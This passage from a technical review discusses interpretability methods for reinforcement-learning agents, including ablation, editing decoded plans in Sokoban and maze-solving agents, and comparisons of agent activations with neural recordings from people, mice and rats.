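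Removing the two groups of units also impaired the agents in different ways. Without proceed units, the agents poked 73% less often, but their misses did not rise. Without hold units, they poked about as often as before but missed more, because they no longer waited for their partner. This double dissociation between two measures of behaviour occurs within the same networks, which makes it much better evidence of specific roles than a comparison between separately trained agents.

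The measures aren't independent, though. An agent that pokes 73% less often has fewer chances to poke at the wrong moment, so its count of misses could stay level even if it got worse at waiting. The share of its pokes made while its partner was far away would be a cleaner measure. The random units also differed from the tuned ones in what they encoded. Both tuned groups tracked the agent's own distance from its port as well as its partner's, and losing information about its own position might be enough to disrupt its timing. Removing units that track only the agent's position would test this.

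UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* presents the ablations as confirmation that specialised circuits drive cooperation in both mice and artificial agents. But in the mice, Jiang and colleagues inhibited neurons across the anterior cingulate cortex without selecting them by tuning, and they say the causal role of particular representations there has yet to be tested.

Their result for agents doesn't contradict Morcos and colleagues' result for classifiers. Morcos and colleagues removed selective units one at a time, which leaves any redundant copies in place. Removing many similarly tuned units together removes the copies too, so it tests whether the agent needs the signal they share, even though it might not need any single one of them. A weakly tuned unit can also matter on its own. Unit 54 of Norton's Pong agent had almost no tuning to action, but removing it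 alone lowered the agent's score by 12 points.

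## Editing decoded variables to test whether the agent uses them

Editing a decoded variable is a more specific test than ablation. If ablating a group of units ruins an agent's foraging, the agent needed those units, but the damage doesn't show what they contributed. In an editing experiment, the investigator changes the activations so that a decoder reads a different value, then checks whether the agent acts as if that value were true.

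Editing a decoded variable is the counterpart of stimulating neurons with a known preference. Merel and colleagues' replay of spin activity in the virtual rodent was less selective. It copied whole patterns of activity, so it didn't show which variable in them mattered.

### The smallest edit

A linear decoder with weights $p$ takes the reading $h\cdot p$ from the activations $h$. To raise the reading to a chosen level $a$, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use the smallest change that is sufficient:

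$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\; a - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

The change points along $p$ because any perpendicular component would alter the activations without altering the reading. For example, with two units, $p = (1,2)$, $h = (1,0)$ and a target of $a = 6$, the reading is 1, which is 5 short of the target. Since $\lVert p\rVert^2$ is also 5, the edit adds $p$ exactly once, giving $h' = (2,2)$ and a new reading of 2 + 4 = 6.

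A simpler method is to add $p$ once, whatever the current reading, which raises the reading by 5. In this example the two methods agree. But from $h = (-4,0)$, adding $p$ once only brings the reading to 1, while the formula would add $p$ twice. From $h = (7,0)$, the reading is already high enough, so the formula would change nothing, but adding $p$ once would raise it to 12.

The arithmetic guarantees the decoder's new reading, so only the agent's behaviour, or activity that the investigator didn't edit, can count as evidence that the agent uses the variable. An edit that produces exactly the intended reading can still fail to change behaviour if the decoder relies on units that later layers don't use. Suppose both units follow the variable but later layers use only unit 1. Unit 1 contributed 1 of the 5 points by which the reading rose, and unit 2 contributed 4, so most of the edit went into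 a unit that doesn't affect the agent's actions.

Redundant copies cause a different problem, because a strong edit to one copy can control an agent without reproducing how it normally works. In the toy network from the ablation section, the agent pushes right when A + B + C is greater than 5, where A and B both equal the signal and C stays near 5. If the signal is +1 and the investigator changes A to −1, the sum is about 5 and the direction of the push depends on chance. Changing A to −3 makes the agent push left every time, but A never takes that value in normal operation. Changing both A and B to −1 also makes it push left, and the network does encounter that state in normal operation.

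### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, gave an early demonstration of editing a trained agent's activations. They found 11 channels that tracked the location of a piece of cheese in the maze. A channel in a convolutional network is a grid of units that apply the same weights to different parts of the input, so a high activation at one point in the grid can indicate something at the corresponding point in the maze. The researchers steered which goal the agent pursued by changing a single activation or by adding simple vectors to the activations.

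Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and possible to retarget. Eleven channels track the cheese, so silencing one might have little effect, but a false signal at a single point in the network was enough to redirect the agent. The experiment shows that the edited activity influences where the agent goes. It is less clear whether that activity should be called a goal, because an agent that drifts towards whatever activates a channel would respond in the same way. Later work on the game Sokoban went further by editing what the agent appeared to plan many moves ahead.

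### The Sokoban agent and its decoders

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Researchers often use the game to study planning because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), studies an agent that uses the deep repeated ConvLSTM, a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent has three recurrent layers and makes three updates per move. Each layer's cell state is an 8-by-8 grid with 32 channels, matching the size of the board, and each position updates mainly from its neighbours. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what a move will do and no procedure for searching through moves. After 250 million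 steps of training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

Guez and colleagues had found that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before moving. This suggested that the agents were planning, but it didn't show what changed inside them during the wait. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would be stored square by square, and looked for two variables:

- Agent direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
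- Box direction: the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended. They trained one set of linear decoders on the 32 activations at the square itself, with 160 weights for the five possible answers, and another on the surrounding 3-by-3 patch, with 1,440 weights. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 on different levels for testing. As a baseline, they gave the same decoders the raw observation.

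Most squares have the label "never", so they scored each answer separately with F1, which is high only if a decoder finds most of the squares with that answer and is usually right when it gives it. Averaging their scores over the five answers gives these results for layer 2:

| Variable | Decoder's input | One square | 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | Activations | 0.93 | 0.95 |
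| Box direction | Observation | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Agent direction | Activations | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent direction | Observation | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Widening the patch helped the observation decoders much more than the activation decoders, so the network seems to store information about each square at that square's position. However, the baseline is easy to beat, because a decoder given only one square's contents has no information about walls and targets elsewhere, while the activations at that square already include information from across the board.

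The researchers also tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of actions for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Decoders with 10,240 weights that read a layer's entire cell state predicted those actions only slightly better than decoders given the observation. The agent seems to arrange its plan by place rather than by time, like arrows drawn on a map.

### How the plan develops

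The decoded arrows tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra updates, the arrows predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy. This means the network continues to work on the plan while its observation stays the same.

In a set of hand-built levels, the agent needed more time to plan when the plan had to cover a longer distance. Each level has a box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long. To do so, it had to wait two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three steps when it was 14.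 In the decoded plans, a route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed once the route reached the entrance.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their own Sokoban agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. The decoded plan was less accurate when such a cycle began than at the same time in other episodes (F1 of 51% compared with 68%). Its F1 then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. A worse plan has more room to improve, which could explain some of the difference. Stronger evidence is that forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they instead replaced each cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent made the same moves it had originally made after the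 cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

### Editing the plan

All of this could be true even if the plan only accompanied the agent's choices and did not influence them. To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach an area by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Each set had 25 designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option.

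The researchers then edited the cell state by adding decoder weights to it. They added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from decoders with random weights, scaled to a similar length.

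| Layer edited | Agent path: decoder vectors | Agent path: random vectors | Box route: decoder vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoder vectors worked much better, but the random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, around 30% of the time. This may be because a strong unfamiliar signal on the short route is sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. The random vectors' success rates also varied widely between the five sets of weights, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's path. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and edited only the long route, success fell, far more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Much of the success in redirecting the agent's path therefore came from closing the short route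 rather than from indicating the long one.

Disrupting a network can easily make an agent take a worse route, but two other results are harder to explain that way. After an edit, the decoded plan changed to follow the long route even at squares the researchers hadn't touched, so the network had computed the rest of the plan from the edited part. The researchers also used edits to help the agent in 200 blocked-corridor levels that it couldn't solve without waiting. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or an arrow pushing the first box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, which disruption is unlikely to do.

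Decoding and editing worked best in different layers. Box direction was easiest to decode from layer 2, where F1 was 0.93 compared with 0.87 in layer 3, but edits to layer 3 redirected boxes more often. The mismatch was larger in a feedforward Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of layers, where decoders were most accurate in the middle of the network but edits to the first block were highly successful. A later layer may hold a clearer copy of a plan that the network has already used.

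### High decoding accuracy, little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) tested edits on standard hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their decoders took as input the cell states and outputs of all three layers at a square. They applied the minimal edit only at the square where the relevant box, target or agent currently was, and also set the scores of the competing answers to zero. The causal effect is the share of edits after which the agent's action changed as intended.

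| Decoded variable | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Agent direction can be decoded fairly well, but changing it rarely changes what the agent does. The edits show much larger differences in how much the agent uses each variable than the F1 scores suggest. From the F1 scores alone, the agent would appear to use its own direction and the next box about equally, and both somewhat less than box direction.

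The researchers noticed that edits to box direction often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. To allow for this, the best-case column tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without trapping the box. But three attempts will succeed more often than one whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one of three would succeed

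$$1-(1-0.493)^3 = 87\%$$

of the time, which is slightly more than the 82.5% they measured. The same calculation for agent direction gives 20%, and they measured 20.7%. The best-case scores therefore don't show that traps explain the failures. Reporting the success rate separately for safe directions and for directions that trap the box would test this.

The 7.1% for agent direction is hard to compare with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's path. Bush and colleagues edited a whole row of squares at every step, in levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and looked at the resulting action, even if the new move made no sense in the level. They also decoded the direction in which the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues decoded the direction from which it enters. The two results are compatible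 if the agent mainly plans how the boxes will move and works out its own steps from that, which both groups consider likely in some form.

The strength of an edit also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the best value of $a$ for each decoder, because low values had no effect and high values made the agent act at random. If they stopped editing after forcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed and followed a better one. They suspect that the surrounding squares still held the old plan and conflicted with the edited square, much as unit B conflicts with an edit to unit A in the toy network.

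### Does the agent search?

Both groups agree that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues describe the process as resembling a parallel bidirectional search, in which several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they meet. They also argue that the agent evaluates its plans. In some levels, the decoded plan first sends a box through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind it to push, then switches to a longer route that works. In others, it first assigns two boxes to the same target, then reassigns one.

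This evidence comes mainly from selected examples in hand-built levels. Evaluating routes would produce some that appear and then disappear, but a simpler process could too. For example, the network might extend routes by a local rule and erase any that run into an obstacle, without estimating how good a route is.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They saw plans change, but found no representation of several plans at once and no mechanism for comparing them. They also couldn't decode a value for each plan. The benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

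Their negative results are weak evidence, because a linear decoder will miss a value that the network stores in another form, and a network could search in a very different order from A*. Part of the disagreement is over the word "evaluation", which Bush and colleagues use to include dropping an unworkable route. The rest is about mechanism, and more decoding was unlikely to resolve it, because a decoder shows the state of the plan at each update but not the calculation that changes it.

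### Reading the plan from single channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by several researchers from the 2024 study, looks for that calculation in the connection weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by eye and found that they could read the plan without a decoder. In 20 channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". Some hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

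To test the labels, the researchers erased a channel's memory, meaning what it had carried over from the previous step, but let it respond to the current observation. This keeps the channel's activations closer to their usual range than zeroing would. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the 37 other channels cut that share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

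They then edited the channels directly and counted how often they could make the agent take any alternative action. This count can be compared with the earlier best-case scores.

| Edited activity | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Decoder for box direction | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Decoder for agent direction | 20.7% |

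The near-perfect score at the top is expected because those channels hold the action that the agent is about to take and pass it to the output, so editing them reveals little about planning. The paper argues that the earlier decoders found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, like unit 2 in the example with $p = (1,2)$. The improvement from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent direction supports this. The improvement for box direction is less than 4 points, with a margin of error of more than 2 points on each score, so the earlier decoder had already found most of the causal representation.

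The larger advance is in explaining how the plan grows. The researchers followed the weights from one update to the next and found four steps:

1. Weights from the input activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent, which starts short pieces of route.
2. Other weights extend each piece by copying its activation to the next square. In a channel for moving right, one set copies activation to the right, away from a box, and another copies it to the left, back from a target. Weaker weights pass activation to channels for other directions, which lets a route turn a corner.
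3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same copying weights carry these back along a route that has hit an obstacle and erase its last few squares, so another route can develop.
4. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest suppresses the rest.

Growing a route from both ends saves time. If each end advanced one square per update, an eight-square gap would close in four updates instead of eight. The copying weights also encode some knowledge of the game, because they place activation where a box would end up after a push. The network therefore learned part of a model of its environment, although it wasn't explicitly designed to.

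To test the last step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but within a few updates one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They also predicted from their account that multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 would help the network sustain routes longer than any in training, which much larger boards require. With this change, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level.

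The weights are much better evidence that routes grow from both ends than the pictures of decoded plans are. The researchers also found the copying weights and the inhibition between directions in four more networks trained from other seeds. In the level with two routes, the network represented two competing plans at the same time and had a mechanism for selecting one, which answers one of the doubts raised in the 2024 study.

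Whether the network evaluates the competing plans is debatable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares the activations in the path channels to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the route with the strongest activations. But each step reduces the agent's reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, and the activations don't reflect length at all. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, which a procedure that compared the routes' rewards would not do.

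By the definition in the 2024 study, the network generates several partial plans and selects one, but it selects by strength and speed of connection rather than by predicted outcome. Readers who accept activation strength as a rough measure of value can call this search, while those who require a comparison of outcomes can call it a set of local rules that usually finds the same answer. The paper treats it as search and concludes that the agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. That conclusion depends on treating activation strength as a rough measure of value, but the account of how routes start, grow and suppress one another does not.

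## Comparing agents with recordings from brains

To test whether an agent and a brain handle a task in similar ways, researchers record neural activity from a person or animal doing the task, give an agent a matching task, and measure how similar the two sets of activity are. They either use regression to predict the neural activity from the agent's activations or compare the geometry of population activity in the two systems.

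### Predicting neural activity from activations

Suppose a person plays Pong in a brain scanner. The investigator feeds the frames the person saw to a trained agent and saves its activations. Ridge regression then uses these activations to predict the signal from each voxel, a small block of tissue that the scanner measures as one signal. The method is the same as for a decoder, except that the target is brain activity instead of a task variable. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals in runs held out of the fitting. Slow drift can inflate this correlation just as it inflates the tuning of single units, so the null distribution has to preserve the drift.

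A score above chance shows that the two systems have something in common, but this may only be the input. Almost any network that receives the picture can predict a voxel that responds to brightness. An untrained network with the same layers is a useful baseline, as it is for decoding. Comparison with simpler models, such as the raw pixels or the button presses, shows whether a network is needed at all. Comparison with a network of similar size trained for another purpose, such as reconstructing the picture, shows whether learning from reward made a difference.

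Putting competing models into one regression also helps, as baselines do for decoding. If an agent's activations explain little of the recorded activity beyond what the animal's movements explain, most of the agent's apparent success comes from information about movement, which many other models would also contain.

Noise in the recordings limits how well any model can do. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of a neuron's repeatable response and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise. The expected correlation $r$ between two recordings under identical conditions, and the highest correlation $\rho_{\max}$ that a perfect model could reach, are

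$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r}$$

If repeated recordings have a correlation of 0.25, a perfect model would score 0.5. A model that scores 0.4 then explains 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the variance that any model could explain. If repeated recordings had a correlation of 0.9, the same score would be poor. The maximum possible score is hard to measure during free behaviour, because nobody plays exactly the same game of Pong twice. Showing people the same recorded game twice would provide repeats, but those people would be watching instead of playing.

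### Comparing the shapes of population activity

Regression fits a separate weight for every combination of neuron and feature, which gives it a lot of freedom. Comparisons of shape, such as RSA, usually allow less. Procrustes analysis compares two sets of points directly, after moving, rotating and rescaling one to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d = \min_{b,R,c}\ \frac{\lVert X-(bYR+c)\rVert^2}{\lVert X-\bar X\rVert^2}$$

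Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the matching points of the two systems, $b$ is a scale, $R$ a rotation or reflection, $c$ a shift, and $\bar X$ the average of the points in $X$. The distance is 0 if the shapes are identical.

*Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* trained a recurrent network on a reaching task that monkeys had also performed, with one module representing premotor cortex and another representing primary motor cortex. The modules' activity matched the recordings more closely within each area than across areas. This comparison is a useful control because such a difference would be less likely if the network resembled the monkeys only because it made the same movements.

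Comparing shapes works best with many conditions. If an experiment has only three conditions and the investigator averages the activity in each into one point, the shape is always a triangle, and two unrelated triangles can easily look alike.

### Deep Q-networks and people playing Atari

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people while they played Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. Each person played for four and a half hours. The researchers ran the frames from these games through DQNs that had learned to play without any human data. They reduced the activations in each of a DQN's four hidden layers to 100 principal components and used these to predict the activity in every voxel.

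The network predicted activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the back of the brain to the parietal lobe and helps guide action. It also predicted activity in posterior parietal, motor and premotor cortex. A linear decoder predicted from the hidden layers whether the person moved left or right, with 84.3% accuracy in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders (chance was 50%).

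Cross and colleagues compared the DQN with four other models, based on the player's movements, principal components of the pixels, a DQN trained on a different game, and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images without any reward. The DQN trained on the game being played predicted brain activity best in all but one participant. The DQN trained on a different game is an especially useful control because it has the same architecture and learning algorithm. Its lower score shows that learning the particular game improved the match.

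Both that network and the autoencoder still did better than the pixel components, so part of the match comes from non-linear image processing that isn't specific to the game. The controls did not include an untrained DQN, which would have shown how much of this part requires any training. When Cross and colleagues put the main models into one analysis, the DQN layers explained variance that the autoencoder and the pixel components did not, and vice versa, so the DQN left out some of what the brain was doing.

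In many studies of vision, early layers of a network match early visual areas and later layers match later areas. Cross and colleagues instead found that every region, including early visual cortex, best matched the DQN's last two hidden layers. They suggest that the retina and other structures compress the image heavily before it reaches the cortex, while the DQN's first layer remains close to the pixels. In Pong, the first layer's similarity matrix correlated at 0.9 with that of the pixels.

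To find out what the network and the brain had in common, the researchers labelled the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball in every frame of Pong. The similarity matrix for these features correlated at 0.53 with that of the DQN's third layer and 0.55 with that of the fourth, compared with 0.058 for the pixels. The feature matrix also correlated significantly with brain activity in every region tested, in all six people.

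The third layer has 64 filters, each detecting one feature across the screen. In Pong, the filters that carried more information about the ball and paddles also predicted brain activity better. In Enduro, a filter that responded to cars and the sides of the road was one of the best predictors in all six participants. A filter that responded to the score at the bottom of the screen was one of the worst in five of them. Zahavy and colleagues had found that their DQN's value estimates were sensitive to the score digits, so the network and human players may differ in this respect.

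Enduro also allowed a test of which details the brain discards. The game's colours change with the weather and time of day, but these changes had no measurable relation to what players did. Filters that were insensitive to the changes matched posterior parietal cortex more closely than they matched early visual cortex. This makes a purely visual explanation of the parietal match less likely. It doesn't show that parietal cortex learned to ignore the colours as the network did, and most of the network's filters still carried some information about them.

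### Value and policy cells in mice

In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kinds of tuning in agents and mice and counted the cells that had each kind. Nine mice used a joystick to steer an object around a 10-centimetre square arena and earned water when it reached a 4-centimetre square in the centre. Expert mice succeeded on 99.95% of trials. The researchers imaged thousands of neurons in six regions of the cortex and treated two of those regions as posterior parietal cortex.

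Suhaimi and colleagues trained agents on the same task with an actor-critic algorithm, trying 1,620 combinations of architecture and training settings and averaging four runs of each. The agents that performed best had many units tuned to value and many tuned to the policy. Both kinds were most common when the actor and critic shared a deep network. The researchers chose the agent for the main comparison by its performance on the task, which is a strength of the design because choosing the closest match to the mice from 1,620 models would have produced some resemblance by luck.

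The only reward came at the end of each trial, so the value of a position $s$ depended only on how long the animal usually took to finish from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T-t}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the current time and $T$ the end of the trial. The researchers called a neuron a value neuron if its map of preferred object positions correlated with the map of $V$ more strongly than expected by chance. Of 5,273 neurons tuned to position, 22.9% qualified, compared with 17.9% expected by chance, an excess of about 260 neurons. The evidence for policy neurons was stronger. Of 2,090 neurons tuned to both position and movement, 17.4% qualified as policy neurons, compared with 5.6% expected by chance.

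Value neurons are hard to distinguish from neurons that respond when the object is near the centre, because value was highest there. Suhaimi and colleagues addressed this by using two sizes of reward. In both the agents and the mice, spatial tuning was related to the difference in reward, which a preference for the centre would not explain.

The match with parietal cortex specifically is less certain. The researchers compared each of the two parietal areas with four other regions. Four of these eight comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 for value neurons, and five did for policy neurons. Learning also increased the share of policy neurons in several other regions, including secondary motor cortex. Parietal cortex therefore differs from its neighbours in degree. Suhaimi and colleagues also report that the value and policy representations were critical for performance in both systems. Such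 evidence is relevant to whether a mouse uses these signals, which counting tuned cells cannot establish.

### A virtual rodent that imitates real rats

In Cross and colleagues' study, the person and the DQN could have chosen different actions on the same frame. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reduced this mismatch in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024, corrected 2025) by training a simulated rat to copy the movements of real rats. Merel and colleagues' earlier virtual rodent had learned its own ways of moving, so no real animal was making the same movement at the same moment.

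The researchers recorded whole-body movement and neural activity while rats moved freely. They then trained a network to make a simulated body reproduce the recorded movements. The network had to solve an inverse dynamics problem, which means finding the forces that produce a desired movement. These forces depend on the body's mass and posture and on contact with the ground, so two movements with similar joint angles can require quite different forces.

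The neural recordings came from the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computer models of movement, the network's activity fitted these recordings better than models based on features of the movement that neurons might represent. This favours the idea that the two regions help control the body rather than merely encode features such as limb positions.

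The comparison is relative, so a model can beat its competitors and still explain only a small part of a neuron's activity, although The Decoder, a news site, reported that the network accurately predicted neural activity in the rats. A trained network also provides many non-linear combinations of posture and movement, some of which may predict neural activity well even if they are unrelated to forces. Inverse dynamics would be a more convincing explanation if the network also predicted neural activity better than a network with the same inputs and size trained on a different task, such as predicting the rat's next posture.

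Aldarondo and colleagues later found a bug that had removed some spikes from their recordings, which caused their quality checks to reject many usable neurons. Correcting it raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. They report that every result held, with effects of similar size. This suggests that the results didn't depend on which neurons passed the original checks, since more than half of the striatal neurons had been missing from the first analysis. The added neurons come from the same recordings, so the new analysis isn't an independent replication.

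The agent's training provides little evidence about how rats learn to move, because the agent learned by copying recorded movements, and a young rat has no recording of its future body to copy. The network is best understood as a model of what a skilled controller has to compute.

### Risk-taking in agents and patients

In *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, a preprint from August 2026, Price, Liu and colleagues used agents to predict how people would differ from one another. In their task, the player inflates a balloon and can stop at any time. A bigger balloon earns more points, but a popped one earns nothing. For the agents, the popping size varied around an average that stayed the same for 50 balloons, and they had to learn that average from experience.

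The researchers trained 400 agents with PPO, using ten seeds in each of 40 conditions. The conditions differed in how strongly they rewarded large balloons, how much they punished pops, and whether the agent observed its reward. The researchers sorted the agents by activity patterns in their 64-unit recurrent layers and found two groups with clear strategies. The 227 "Bimodal" agents tended to stop early when balloons were small on average and late when they were large. The 60 "Explorer" agents were more cautious and worked out the right size slowly over the 50 balloons. The Bimodal agents scored more points without popping significantly more balloons. The researchers left out the other 113 agents, which had no clear strategy.

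In both groups, the recurrent activity traced arcs arranged along an axis of balloon size, which the researchers found with a regression relating activity to average balloon size. In the Bimodal agents, the axis lay close to the first principal component, at an average angle of 27.7 degrees, and the arcs clustered towards its two ends. In the Explorer agents, the average angle was 69.3 degrees.

Price and colleagues then studied 44 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. Three patients did the task twice, for a total of 47 sessions. The researchers clustered the sessions by behaviour into 38 Bimodal and 9 Explorer. The Bimodal group scored higher, but total score was one of the measures used for the clustering, so some difference was to be expected.

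They recorded 597 neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes, 473 from the Bimodal group and 124 from the Explorer group. Individual neurons did not distinguish the groups. Activity differed significantly between balloon sizes in 4.2% of Bimodal neurons and 5.6% of Explorer neurons, about what a 5% threshold would produce by chance.

When the researchers pooled the neurons in each group and averaged over trials, however, the Bimodal activity formed arcs ordered by balloon size, much like those of the Bimodal agents. The first three principal components explained 57.7% of the variance in the Bimodal group and 32.9% in the Explorer group. The arcs don't contradict the single-neuron result, because many weak signals can add up to a clear population signal. But so few neurons showed any tuning that the population result needs a strict test against noise. The researchers also fitted the size axis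 to the same activity that they projected onto it, which tends to separate the balloons even in random data. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled balloon colours would show how much separation to expect by chance.

#### How well the patients match the agents

The match holds for only one of the two groups. The agents' activity suggested that cautious patients would have a size axis, but the Explorer patients' activity had no clear order by balloon size. Price and colleagues say that it looked different from the Explorer agents' activity. The smaller number of recorded neurons may be part of the reason.

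The axis angles don't support the match either. Price and colleagues report an angle of 114.0 degrees for the Bimodal patients and 64.8 degrees for the Explorer patients, and call the pattern analogous to the agents'. But a principal component has no preferred direction, so an angle of 114 degrees is equivalent to 180 − 114, or 66 degrees. They made this conversion for the agents but not for the patients.

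| Group | Angle between size axis and first component |
|---|---|
| Bimodal agents | 27.7° |
| Explorer agents | 69.3° |
| Bimodal patients | 66.0° (reported as 114.0°) |
| Explorer patients | 64.8° |

On the same scale, the two groups of patients are almost identical, and both are close to the Explorer agents. Two random directions in three dimensions are 57 degrees apart on average, so neither angle shows that the size axis lines up with the first component.

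An RSA seems to separate the patients more clearly, but it uses only three distances. The researchers compared the neural distances between red (small), orange (medium) and yellow (large) balloons with the differences in size. The average rank correlation was 0.32 for the Bimodal group and −0.28 for the Explorer group. Since red and yellow differ most in size, the correlation depends only on whether their neural distance is the largest, the middle or the smallest of the three. With the usual correction for ties, it can only be 0.82, 0 or −0.82. So when the researchers repeatedly resampled the Bimodal group's neurons, the red–yellow distance was the largest more often than it was the smallest, by about 39 percentage points. The reported p-value below 0.001 compares two sets of 10,000 resamples, so drawing more resamples would make it smaller without any more patients.

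The neural distances also fit the patients' behaviour poorly. Compared with the Explorer group, the Bimodal group had a larger difference in inflation time between yellow and orange balloons, but a shorter neural distance between those colours. The Bimodal group also had a longer neural distance between red and orange, although the groups did not differ in how much longer they inflated orange balloons than red ones.

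The trajectories pool neurons from many brains, with about 13 per session on average, so they don't describe any one patient. The independent samples are the patients, and the Explorer group has only nine sessions, so one or two unusual patients could change its shape considerably. Price and colleagues checked the effect of unequal neuron counts by drawing random sets of 124 Bimodal neurons and measuring their Procrustes distance from the Explorer shape. The full Bimodal shape was closer to the Explorer shape than most of these smaller sets were. That doesn't rule out noise as the cause of the difference between the groups, because two noisy shapes will usually differ too. A better test would reassign whole patients to the two groups at random, repeat the analysis, and count how often the shapes differ as much as they did in the real groups.

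The patients and agents also had different ways to predict a balloon's size. The researchers had told the patients how balloon colour related to reward, so the colour indicated the likely size as soon as a balloon appeared. The agents saw no colours and had to infer the size from earlier balloons. Their size axis therefore reflects what they had learned from recent outcomes. The patients' brain activity that distinguishes red from yellow in the first second could instead reflect the colour, the expected reward or the planned inflation time. Giving the patients balloons of one colour, with an average size that changed every 50 balloons, would make the comparison much closer.

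### When different models fit equally well

Even a close match leaves several explanations open. Suppose one network has activations $h$ and another has activations $h' = Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. For any weights $w$,

$$w\cdot h = (M^{-\top}w)\cdot h'$$

so ordinary regression on either network can make exactly the same predictions. One pole-balancing agent might receive the pole's angular velocity as an input, while another calculates it from successive images. If both have the same information in their last layer, they will predict a neuron equally well, although only one of them had to compute the velocity.

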